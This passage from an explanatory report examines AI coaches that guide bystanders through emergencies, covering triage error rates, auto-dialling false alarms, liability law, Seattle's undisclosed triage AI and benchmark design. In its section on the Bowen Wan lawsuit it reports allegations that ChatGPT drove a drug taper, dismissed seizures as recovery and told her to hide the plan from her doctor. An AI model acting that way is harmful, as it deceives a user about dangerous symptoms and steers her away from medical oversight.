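| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health | 64 answers on 4 cases | 51.6% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, six models, original format | 48 answers on the same 4 cases | 16.7% |
| Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 questions | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 questions | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Grok 4.1 | 50 questions | 22% |
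| Hua and colleagues, 11 models with a short safety instruction | 51 messages | 9.8% to 56.9% |
| *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* | Psychiatric emergencies | 6.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Hua and colleagues count same-day care as urgent, so a miss in their test is worse than one in the first two rows. The better chatbots seem to miss about 5% to 10% of emergencies when somebody describes the case clearly. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models, and its results are consistent with that estimate. Overall, the models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, and most of their errors were in milder cases.

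Models are worse at asking for missing facts before they recommend anything. In CARE-Bench, only 33.5% of answers did this when a message was too vague to act on, such as "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", even with the safety instruction.

### What over-triage costs

An AI that told everyone to call an ambulance would miss almost no urgent cases. In CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases (9.8%) but sent 16.5% of non-urgent cases to urgent care. Gemini Pro sent only 6.0% of non-urgent cases to urgent care but missed 37.3% of urgent ones. If 100 of every 10,000 people who describe symptoms need urgent care, an AI with GPT-5.5's rates would send about 90 of those 100 to urgent care, along with about 1,630 people who don't need it.

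Emergency dispatchers already give high priority to many patients who do not need it. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, 89% of the injured patients who did not need high priority received it, and only 38% of all high-priority patients needed it. Researchers use "over-triage" to mean either the share of patients not needing high priority who receive it or the share of high-priority patients who do not need it. The range of 23.4% to 78% that *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints* cites from other studies may therefore mix different measures.

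*Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, a Finnish study, explains that a crew rushing to a minor case may be unable to respond at once to a critical one. It also describes some over-triage as necessary, because a service that sent no unneeded ambulances would leave some cardiac arrests waiting.

An AI that overestimates how urgent cases are can still avoid many unnecessary ambulance calls if it separates "see a doctor today" from "call an ambulance now". When someone is unconscious and not breathing normally, it can advise calling an ambulance immediately, because the chance of cardiac arrest is far higher than needed to justify the call.

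### Call first, with both hands free

The call comes first when an adult has collapsed, because compressions alone rarely restart a heart. ILCOR advises a lone helper with a mobile phone to dial, switch on the speaker and start CPR immediately. Calling this way delays compressions by only a few seconds.

Deciding whether to call or treat first is harder when the nearest phone is some distance away. Under traditional resuscitation guidelines, a lone helper fetches help first for an adult but gives a child a minute or two of CPR before leaving, because a child's heart is more likely than an adult's to have stopped from lack of oxygen. Some problems need treatment before or during the call. A choking person who can't breathe needs back blows at once, and a spurting wound needs firm pressure while someone else calls or the helper dials by voice.

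If a second helper is present, the coach should assign jobs by name: "Tom, call 911, put it on speaker and stay right next to her." If Tom makes the call from the hall, the person helping the patient can't hear the dispatcher's instructions. Once the dispatcher has the address, Tom can unlock the front door or fetch an AED, as long as he leaves the phone beside the patient.

Calling emergency services may cut off an AI on the helper's phone, because a call usually takes over the microphone and speaker. The AI should give the next step before the call ("Dial, put it on speaker, then push hard on the middle of his chest") or move to a second phone.

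Software can also lose contact with people during the handover. In the Kenyan chatbot that Mittal and colleagues tested, alerting a clinician closed the conversation. One simulated mother then said she heard voices telling her to harm her baby, and her message went to a menu. The team changed the software so that a human operator joins the conversation before it closes.

### Whether the AI should dial

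Phones, watches and cars already call emergency services on their own. When an iPhone or Apple Watch detects a possible severe crash, it sounds an alarm. If the owner does not dismiss the alarm within 20 seconds, the device sends an automated voice message to the nearest 911 centre, according to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*.

Skiers set off Apple's crash alerts by falling. The 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 of these alerts one November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Two call-takers looked into every one. Often nobody answered when they rang back, and ski patrol had to go and look. The centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, told KUNC (2023), "We are absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need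 it."

Even a low false alarm rate adds up across many users. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a trial in which 23 people at risk of falling carried phones for a total of 2,070 days. The software caught 27 of their 37 falls and raised one false alarm per 46 days of use. At that rate, a million users would get nearly 22,000 false alarms a day, and many of the real falls would not need an ambulance either.

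European cars have eCall, which dials the emergency number after a crash or when someone presses a button. In the UK in 2024, about a third of the automatic calls and three quarters of the manual ones were false alarms, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). In Finland, the transport agency Traficom reports that 80% of all eCalls and 94% of button calls are false. In both countries, button calls were more likely to be false than automatic ones, which suggests that automatic dialling is not the main fault.

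The benefits of eCall are harder to establish. *10 years of eCall in the EU*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), treats eCall's ability to save lives as proven. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) studied the system in Finland from 2019 to 2023 and could not identify an accident in which it had prevented a death. They expect it to save about one life a year there as more cars have it.

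An AI coach has an advantage over a crash sensor because it has been talking to the helper. If the helper answers no to both opening questions, the AI should call immediately and tell the helper, "I'm calling 911 now. You'll hear a dispatcher." The dispatcher can then check the story with the helper in seconds, so a mistaken call does little harm.

Silence is a weaker reason to call emergency services. If a man reports crushing chest pain and then stops replying, the AI should sound an alarm, wait briefly, and then call. It should tell the dispatcher that it is automated and why it is calling. It should also stay on the line to answer questions, because much of the work in Summit County came from messages with nobody there to answer them.

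### What to tell the dispatcher

The dispatcher needs the place, the patient's condition, the time of collapse and what the helper has done. Suppose an AI has been coaching a woman for two minutes when the call connects. It might say:

> "This is an automated assistant with a caller at 14 Mill Lane, second floor. Her husband, aged 61, is unconscious and not breathing normally. She saw him collapse at 8:12. She started chest compressions at 8:14 and is still pushing. There is no defibrillator yet. She's on speaker and can hear you."

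This takes about 20 seconds, and she can push throughout. The address comes first, as on any emergency call. The AI should stop if the dispatcher interrupts, because the dispatcher may need only one of these facts to send the ambulance.

The AI should report that the man is "not breathing normally", which his wife observed, rather than that he had a heart attack, which would be its guess. The crew can use the time of collapse to work out how long he went without blood flow, and the AI should take that time from the phone's clock because it is more reliable than a frightened person's memory. If nobody saw him fall, the AI should give the time his wife found him and the time someone last spoke to him.

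The AI should also say when it doesn't know something. A language model can produce a plausible detail that nobody gave it, and an invented flat number may delay the crew more than a missing one. The AI should read the address back to the helper before the call, and if it has only the phone's estimated location, it should say that nobody has confirmed it. Less urgent details, such as the patient's cholesterol tablets, can wait until someone asks.

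When the crew arrive, they need to know what has happened since the call, such as how many shocks the AED gave or when somebody tightened a tourniquet. The coach should let them read these details on the phone's screen or hear them spoken.

### When the call fails or nobody will make it

If the phone shows no signal, the helper should try the emergency number anyway, because in many countries a phone can use any available network for that call. Some phones can also send a text by satellite. If neither works, a second person should go for help with a written note of the location and the patient's condition. A lone helper should stop any severe bleeding, or roll an unconscious but breathing patient onto his side, before leaving. For an adult in cardiac arrest, leaving to get help makes sense if it is a few minutes away. If help is hours away, neither staying nor leaving is likely to save the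 patient, and the coach should not send the helper into danger.

Where there is no ambulance service, the coach has to help organise transport. It should ask who has a car, find out which hospital can treat the problem, and have someone phone ahead. Cardiac arrest is the hardest case, because a helper told to continue CPR until help arrives has no point at which to stop if nobody is coming. The coach should try to reach a health worker who can advise on when to stop. If it can't, it should tell the exhausted helper that she is allowed to stop.

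If emergency services are slow to answer, the helper should stay on the line, because hanging up may lose her place in the queue. She can put the phone on speaker and start chest compressions while it rings. An AI can coach her until someone answers, though it may have to run on a second phone.

Some helpers will not call. In the SIM-UT conversations, the simulated patients said that the bleeding was "literally just a tiny amount", that they did not want to waste anyone's time, or that a partner would be home in a couple of hours. The revised Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice in every such scenario. It told the woman whose partner was at work to ask a neighbour or take a taxi. The revised South African chatbot was less successful. It refused to say that a child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, but never advised anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

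A coach should lower the urgency only for a new observation that would have changed its first decision, such as "He's sitting up and talking", and not for a reassurance like "his brother says he's always like this". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that 13.3% of borderline answers changed when family or friends offered reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Nearly half of all the changes were towards more urgent care, so such remarks seem to shift the model's answers in both directions.

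If a bystander won't call emergency services, the AI should ask why, because someone who dreads talking to a dispatcher may let the AI do the talking. If the patient is unconscious and the bystander still refuses, the AI should say that it is calling, and then call. A conscious adult patient who understands the danger may refuse an ambulance, which raises the same dispute that crisis lines face over sending help without consent.

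### When the dispatcher and the AI disagree

As soon as the dispatcher starts giving instructions, the AI should say, "Follow the dispatcher now," and go quiet. The dispatcher controls the ambulance, follows the local protocol and can ask the helper questions directly. A helper who hears two voices may also stop chest compressions while she works out which to obey. The AI should also switch off the beat it plays for compressions, because it could clash with the dispatcher's counting.

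The objection to the AI staying silent is that dispatchers are sometimes wrong, for instance when a caller has described gasping as breathing. If the AI has heard the helper say that her husband gasps every ten seconds, he could die because it stayed silent.

The AI should tell the dispatcher, once and aloud, what the helper has said about the patient's breathing: "She told me he's gasping about every ten seconds." It should not give the helper instructions that conflict with the dispatcher's. The dispatcher can then act on the reported fact without having to trust the AI's judgement. The Copenhagen dispatchers seldom trusted an AI's judgement when all they saw was an alert.

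This rule will occasionally fail a patient who needs CPR, when the dispatcher hears the fact and still decides against it. The case for yielding is weakest there because unneeded compressions do little harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether a helper would follow an AI that contradicted a dispatcher. If the dispatcher hangs up or the line drops, the AI should resume coaching, tell the helper to start CPR if their answers call for it, and call back.

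## Who is responsible when an AI guides a bystander

Suppose an AI defers to a dispatcher who is wrong, and the patient dies. The helper followed the dispatcher's instructions, the dispatcher relied on the helper's account, and the AI's developer had written the rule about deferring months earlier. It seems fair to hold each of them responsible for what they could know and control, but in an emergency the person who knows the relevant facts is rarely the one who controls what is done.

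| Party | What they can know at the time | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Usually nothing | Nothing, apart from wishes recorded earlier |
| Helper | What she sees and hears, but often not what it means | Her own hands, and whether to carry on |
| Dispatcher | What the helper reports, and the local protocol | The ambulance, and the instructions once on the line |
| Deploying service, such as a call centre or app company | Little about this call, but the error rate over many calls if it measures one | Which calls the AI handles, and who supervises it |
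| AI developer | Nothing about this call, but how the AI did in tests | The AI's training, testing and updates, all beforehand |

The helper can see the patient best but has the least training to interpret what they see. The developer has the most influence over the instructions, but only before the patient collapses. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so responsibility that seems to belong to the AI has to fall on someone listed in the table.

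### How the law treats people who help

Every US state has a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who give emergency help from paying damages for ordinary mistakes. The details vary, but the helper usually has to act in good faith and without pay. The protection clearly covers a rib cracked during CPR, but it doesn't cover gross negligence, which means carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake.

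Good Samaritan laws may protect helpers less than people expect. In 2008 California's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against a woman who had pulled a co-worker out of a crashed car, because the state's law then covered only medical care. Legislators widened the law the following year. These laws may not cover care-home staff at work. They also give the helper only a defence in court, so a family can still sue.

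A bystander who does CPR on an AI's instructions probably keeps her Good Samaritan protection, as she would if a dispatcher had given them. Following a strange instruction is legally riskier. If an AI told her to cut open a choking man's throat and she did, a court would have to decide whether trusting the AI was an ordinary mistake or gross negligence.

Most US states do not require bystanders to help, but Germany does. Someone there who fails to give necessary help in an emergency can face up to a year in prison or a fine, if helping was reasonable and would not have put them in serious danger. Germany's public accident insurance covers helpers who get hurt. A person who can do nothing else may satisfy the duty by calling for help. An AI coach would enable more people to do more than call, and courts might come to expect more of them.

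Many states separately shield 911 centres and their staff from liability except for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and some specifically protect dispatchers who give CPR instructions. Courts have made exceptions where a caller relied on a promise. In 1983 New York's highest court upheld damages after a 911 call-taker told a woman that help was coming but took down the wrong address, and an intruder killed her. An AI that says "the ambulance is on its way" before anyone has sent one makes the same kind of promise without a public agency's immunity.

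### Why the AI's maker is not clearly protected

John Ayers, one of the researchers behind the open-source coach ChatCPR, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that it "remains an open question" how Good Samaritan protections extend to the developers and deployers of such systems. He wants clear rules and considers integration with 911 and human oversight a necessary first step.

The wording of existing laws leaves it unclear whether they protect AI systems and the companies that supply them. Good Samaritan laws typically protect an unpaid person at the scene. A company that charges for its app is paid, and an AI running in a distant data centre may not count as being at the scene. ChatCPR is free, which removes the problem of payment but not of location. Dispatcher immunity mostly covers public agencies and their staff. Some states extend it to phone companies that run the 911 network,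 and a company that supplies AI to a call centre might argue that it should be covered too. An app that people use before calling 911 has a much weaker claim.

The closest precedent is the automated external defibrillator (AED). A federal law from 2000 protects people who use an AED from liability. It also protects the organisation that acquired the device if it meets certain conditions, such as maintaining the device properly. The law does not extend this immunity to the manufacturer.

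The same arrangement would suit an AI coach. Legislators could fully protect the helper from liability, protect the service that deploys the coach if it monitors calls and installs updates, and leave the developer liable for defects. Society forgives a bystander's mistakes because she had seconds to act and no chance to prepare, but a developer has months to test its product, and one fault can recur in thousands of homes. The main argument for protecting developers too is that fear of lawsuits could keep a useful coach off people's phones, and patients with no other help would lose most.

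### European and American rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists any system intended "to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" as high-risk. The high-risk list also includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

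These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Public authorities may get longer for systems already in use, but high-risk systems intended for them must comply by August 2030 at the latest, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

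An AI coach may not be doing triage if it only counts compressions after a dispatcher has identified the arrest, but it looks very much like a triage system if it asks whether the patient is awake and breathing and then decides whether to call an ambulance. Splitting the product into modules would not help its developer avoid a high-risk classification. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that, under draft guidelines the European Commission put out for consultation in May, one high-risk module makes the whole combined system high-risk.

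General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their status depends on what the provider intends them for. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the draft guidelines call for providers to either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts or accept the duties that come with them. A company that builds and tests an emergency coach would therefore face more rules than one whose chatbot gives the same instructions under terms that forbid relying on it. If people in an emergency use whatever is already on their phones, the chatbot is the one that should face more rules.

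Product liability may apply more broadly. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defect does not have to prove the maker was careless. Free, open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt, so the ChatCPR researchers would probably not be liable. A phone company that built their code into its assistant could be.

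In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and whether it counts again depends largely on its intended use. The FDA's policy on health apps lists first-aid and CPR tutorials as examples of software that is not a device. Its rules treat a CPR aid that gives live feedback on compressions, and may also coach the rescuer through the steps, as a moderate-risk device. An AI that only reads out steps is similar to a tutorial, but one that listens to the helper and corrects her pace is much less so.

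In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that supports medical decisions. That guidance concerns an exemption for software used by health professionals, so it does little to exempt an AI that coaches the public.

State laws fill some of the gap. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Another California law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy. None of these laws was written for bystander emergencies, but a third California law could matter a good deal in them. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

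States also forbid practising medicine without a licence. California exempts "service in the case of emergency", so a neighbour can splint a leg without committing an offence. It isn't settled whether software can provide such a service, but the exemption is more likely to cover CPR-coaching software than a chatbot that plans a course of treatment.

### The suit over Bowen Wan

A lawsuit filed in California on 27 October 2026 may test who is responsible when an untrained person follows an AI's medical instructions step by step. Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (WPXI, 2026) reports that she was losing her job and feared that memory and speech problems would make it hard to find another. The suit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the drug over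 about 25 days, then sped it up.

According to the suit, Wan had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell, and ChatGPT described the symptoms as part of recovery. At one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. The New York Times found in the logs that she raised concerns about the process at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult and trust doctors, but mostly it did not. Wan died on 12 February, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

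Parents who allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy drug are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. They also make product-liability claims. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that coming off the drug contributed to her death.

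Other plaintiffs have brought similar claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, lawyers for Sam Nelson's parents say he died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after following ChatGPT's advice. These claims, like those in the Carrier and Zoroya suits over crisis support, are allegations that have not yet gone to trial.

Wan was deciding about her own body over several weeks and had time to see a doctor, whereas a bystander has minutes and is acting on someone else. The bystander is therefore less to blame for trusting the AI, and the AI bears more of the responsibility for checking. In both cases, the AI gives an instruction, the person reports back, and the AI gives the next instruction. If the allegations are true, the worst failure came after the original schedule, when the plan should have changed in response to new seizures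 but didn't, so a court that looked only at the first answer would miss it.

Even a clear ruling for Wan's parents might do little for the family of a cardiac arrest patient, because most such patients die whatever anyone does. Suppose good coaching would give a 12% chance of survival, and a fault in the AI lowers this to 9%. Of every 100 patients, 91 die, and 3 of those 91 would have lived without the fault. A court usually asks whether the fault more likely than not caused the death, and the chance that it caused any particular death is about 3%. Across 10,000 such calls the fault would cause 300 deaths, yet no single family could prove its case. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, but mainly in malpractice suits against health professionals.

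The fault would show up only in the combined results of many cases, so lawsuits are a poor safeguard for this kind of coaching. Requiring the deploying service to record and review outcomes would catch far more.

### Seattle's undisclosed AI

Responsibility has become hard to trace in Seattle, even though a human makes every decision. The fire department first used software from the Danish company Corti to review completed calls, then switched on live prompts in December 2023 (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). The software monitors every 911 medical call. When it classifies a problem as minor, it suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance straight away.

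The department did not tell callers, and it confirmed the practice only in May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking about it. The city had not reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a person wrongly sent outside the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened".

The 2019 warning about bias came from a city technology officer, who also recommended precautions, including a plan for telling the public. These "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). EMS1 describes the memo's concerns about accents and disabilities, which look well founded because fire chief Harold Scoggins has since said that the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. An accent or a speech disability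 can change all three, regardless of how serious the illness is.

Officials stress that the dispatcher has the final say and that nobody penalises a dispatcher for ignoring a prompt. But the prompts seem to influence dispatchers, since transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (Corti had announced 50%). The department had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off. Nobody can know whether giving dispatchers the final say protects callers until someone counts how often they accept wrong prompts and reject right ones.

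Responsibility moves again after a call is transferred to a nurse. The nurse may order an ambulance from the city's contractor, American Medical Response. Since 2022, those ambulances have been exempt from the city's time limits, and the city does not track the waits. That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours for one and later died without receiving care, according to a suit that the contractor settled in the summer of 2026. The AI did not cause the delay, because her call came before its live prompts were introduced, but it now helps decide which calls go to the nurse.

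At a council hearing in September, Scoggins said such calls are "now out of our system" (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Officials also said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI.

The department has been more open about another Corti product, which ambulance crews have been using to transcribe what patients tell them in a pilot that began in August. Under the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the software beforehand and leave it off if a patient objects. A 911 caller can't wait for a long explanation or easily go elsewhere, so the city would have to tell the public before anyone calls.

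### When the nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), describes a pattern in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The pattern fits both the dispatcher and the bystander. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation they had little practice in because of automation.

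The aftermath was similar when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which was running the test, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been watching a video, so there was some basis for the blame. Elish questions how much of it one person should carry when others designed a job that consists of long, dull watching.

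A bystander is an even easier target for blame. She is the only person there besides the patient, whom she often loves, and she cannot tell a bad instruction from a good one. Good Samaritan laws may protect her from paying damages, but they don't stop her from blaming herself. If her husband died after the AI told her to wait, she may remember that she waited and forget that the AI told her to.

Research on lay rescuers suggests the doubts can last. Mathiesen, Bjørshol and colleagues (2016) interviewed 20 Norwegians who had given CPR, some of whom struggled to cope afterwards. Many tried to find out what had happened to the patient and whether they had done CPR well enough. In a Dutch survey, Zijlstra, Beesems and colleagues (2015) found that most volunteers alerted to nearby cardiac arrests described the emotional impact as mild or bearable, though roughly one in eight called it severe.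 Those volunteers had signed up and trained, and most did not know the patient. An untrained person coached by an AI through CPR on their spouse may find it much harder.

### What the coach should say

Before the first instruction, the coach should say what it is: "I'm an automated assistant. I'll tell you what to do, one step at a time." This takes about five seconds, and the coach can say it while the helper gets the patient onto the floor. EU rules require AI systems to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious. The helper also learns that she does not have to make every decision about what to do next herself.

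During the emergency, the coach should present its decisions as its own. "I want you to start pushing now" is better than "Do you think he needs CPR?", because the question leaves the bystander with a judgement she could regret for years. When something goes wrong, the coach should tell her what to do next without finding fault. "Move your hands up a little" corrects her as well as "You've been pushing too low" does. If she is too exhausted to continue, the coach can say, "You can stop now. I'm telling you to stop."

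Afterwards, what the coach says to comfort the bystander has to be true, or the comfort will not last. If it tells her "You did everything perfectly," she may later read that compressions should be 5 centimetres deep and remember that hers were not. It could instead say, "You called for help and you kept going until they came. Most people whose hearts stop don't survive, even with good CPR." If she could not bring herself to do CPR, it can tell her that many people find they can't, and that she got help to the patient.

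The coach can tell the bystander that the instructions came from the service and that a person there will review them. It should not say "this is my responsibility", because an AI has no way to fulfil that responsibility. A human should then phone her within a few days, answer her questions about the recording and, where privacy rules allow, tell her what happened to the patient. If the review finds that an instruction was wrong, whoever phones should tell her so plainly, even if the company's lawyers would prefer silence. Otherwise she may keep believing the mistake was hers.

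## Testing the instructions and what people do with them

Testing the AI's instructions, then watching what people do when they hear them, lets developers find many faults before a patient dies rather than in a review afterward. Most published tests cover only the instructions, because researchers can test those at a desk, without helpers or manikins.

### Early tests of the words

In February 2023, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana eight spoken questions each about CPR (*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, 2023). Only 9 of the 32 replies suggested calling emergency services. Eleven gave CPR instructions, but seven of those gave them only as text, which is hard to read while doing chest compressions. They also typed the eight questions into ChatGPT, which gave CPR instructions for six. Across all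 five systems, six of the 17 sets of instructions included how fast to push.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot also left things out. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which it played the dispatcher in a cardiac arrest and failed to ask for the address in 5 of 10 conversations. In a separate test about heart attacks, it omitted key first-aid steps in 25% to 45% of cases. All these systems are obsolete, but researchers still test coaches in much the same way, by giving the AI a case, reading its answer and ticking off what it contains.

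### ChatCPR against dispatchers

Desai, Majhail and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, they used two checklists of what CPR instructions should contain. The basic checklist covered essentials such as where to press and how fast, and the advanced one covered what gives the patient the best chance of survival, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

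The researchers tested six general-purpose models on simulated emergencies: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral. The patients ranged from toddlers to older people, and the emergencies included drowning and collapse while jogging. The team then built ChatCPR from training materials for 911 dispatchers and worked through the failures they had seen in the other models. According to MedCity News' *ChatGPT Wants to Improve Your Health*, they chose a relatively small and less capable language model so that ChatCPR might eventually run on a phone without an internet connection.

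Finally, they compared ChatCPR's instructions with the CPR instructions that dispatchers gave in 12 public recordings of real 911 calls. The table gives the average checklist score, which is the share of guideline items that the instructions contained.

| Coach and cases | Basic items | Advanced items |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, simulated cases | 90% (range 79–97%) | 70% (range 61–75%) |
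| ChatCPR, same simulated cases | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, same real calls | 100% | 99% |

According to Sensible Medicine, ChatCPR missed only one item in the 12 calls, when it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order. On the basic checklist, the dispatchers fell furthest behind ChatCPR in checking whether the patient was awake, giving the first compression instructions, and telling the caller how deep and how fast to push. On the advanced checklist, the largest gaps were in sending for an AED, explaining chest recoil, and keeping the helper in the right position.

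ChatCPR's perfect score on the simulated cases is weak evidence because the researchers had already used those cases to decide what to fix. The recorded calls were a separate set, which made them a fairer test.

The general models' averages of 90% and 70% are also higher than the dispatchers' 85% and 63%. The cases were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it may mean that almost any fluent model, even one not adapted to CPR, will score higher on a checklist like this than a person handling a real emergency.

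### What the recordings cannot test

Nobody performed CPR in this study, so it can't show whether ChatCPR's instructions would have led to earlier or deeper compressions.

The callers in the recordings were also responding to a dispatcher, not to ChatCPR. For example, a dispatcher might have told a woman to roll her husband onto the floor, and she might have replied that he was wedged behind the bathroom door. ChatCPR might have asked where he was before telling her to move him, but the recording wouldn't contain her answer. Everything she said afterwards would depend on the dispatcher's instructions. The comparison can therefore show that ChatCPR would have mentioned compression depth, but not whether she would still have been listening when it did.

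In all 12 calls, the dispatcher had recognised the arrest and started CPR instructions. The test therefore left out calls in which the dispatcher missed an arrest, where an AI might help most, and calls in which the patient's heart was beating, where it might start CPR unnecessarily. Public recordings may also be unusual, since some become public because the call went notably well or badly.

Twelve calls are enough to show a large difference in average scores but too few to rule out dangerous mistakes. An AI that gives harmful advice in one call in ten has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of giving none in 12 calls. If it does so in one call in a hundred, the chance is 89%.

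The researchers acknowledge much of this. In an interview with MedicalResearch.com, they called for trials with real callers to test whether ChatCPR gets compressions started sooner and improves survival. They also want to know how panicked people would use it, whether voice alone is enough, and what happens when children are screaming in the background.

### Whether a fuller checklist makes a better coach

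Cameron Dezfulian, one of the ChatCPR researchers, argues that missing 10 to 30% of the steps can be the difference between life and death, but that depends on which steps are missed. A helper who is never told where to put her hands may not start. If she is told about letting the chest recoil a minute late, the delay matters much less. A checklist score treats these two errors the same if each counts as one item.

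Some checklist items may not apply to every call. Sending for an AED was one of the dispatchers' largest gaps, but ILCOR advises against sending a lone helper for one. Depending on how the checklist defines "available", a dispatcher could lose a mark for keeping a lone helper on chest compressions.

Extra instructions can also delay the first compression. Suppose a fuller script adds ten items before compressions start, each taking three seconds to say. At the rate in the Singapore study, that 30-second delay would lower the odds of survival by about 21%. A script that gave the same ten items after the helper started pushing would earn the same checklist score without delaying the start.

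The helper also has to remember what she hears. The Thai students reported less mental effort with the shorter script, although it didn't improve their technique. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a higher checklist score leads to better or worse CPR.

A better checklist would separate what the helper must hear before the first chest compression from what can wait, and deduct marks for anything else said before then. It would also record whether the helper had finished each action before the coach gave the next one. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots, can give an AI the lowest mark for conversational quality if its answers are wordy enough to obscure the key information or so brief that they seem dismissive. An emergency test would need to allow shorter answers, because "Harder. Harder." is a good answer to someone doing compressions.

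### HealthBench and its scores

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests health advice of every kind. OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who helped create 5,000 realistic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and *Medmarks* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in all. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets.

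Three of HealthBench's seven themes are especially relevant to emergency coaching. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes them, emergency referral tests whether the model recognises a life-threatening situation and sends the person to suitable care without escalating unnecessarily. Context-seeking tests whether it asks for important missing details. The uncertainty theme tests whether it expresses doubt when the situation or the medical evidence is unclear.

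Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which can be negative for something harmful. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 points for each of six other good pieces of advice. An answer that gives all the other advice but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance still scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. Anyone choosing an emergency coach therefore needs to see the results for the critical items separately.

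HealthBench Consensus comes closer to this, with 34 criteria that several doctors validated for critical behaviours such as emergency referrals. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty. The table gives two older models' scores, taken from an OpenAI chart.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.0% | 59.8% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 88.7% | 92.8% |
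| HealthBench Hard | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The overall HealthBench score nearly doubled from GPT-4o to o3, but the score on the critical behaviours rose by only 4 points. Although the second score had less room to rise, a large overall gain does not imply a large gain in handling emergencies.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) offers a more useful way to analyze the emergency cases. Of the 482 conversations tagged for emergency referral, it keeps the 453 that most doctors placed in the same category. Of these, 139 are emergencies, 134 are not, and 180 are emergencies only if some further fact is true. For each of the last two groups, the paper separately reports how often a model sends people straight to emergency care, because a single average could obscure over-triage.

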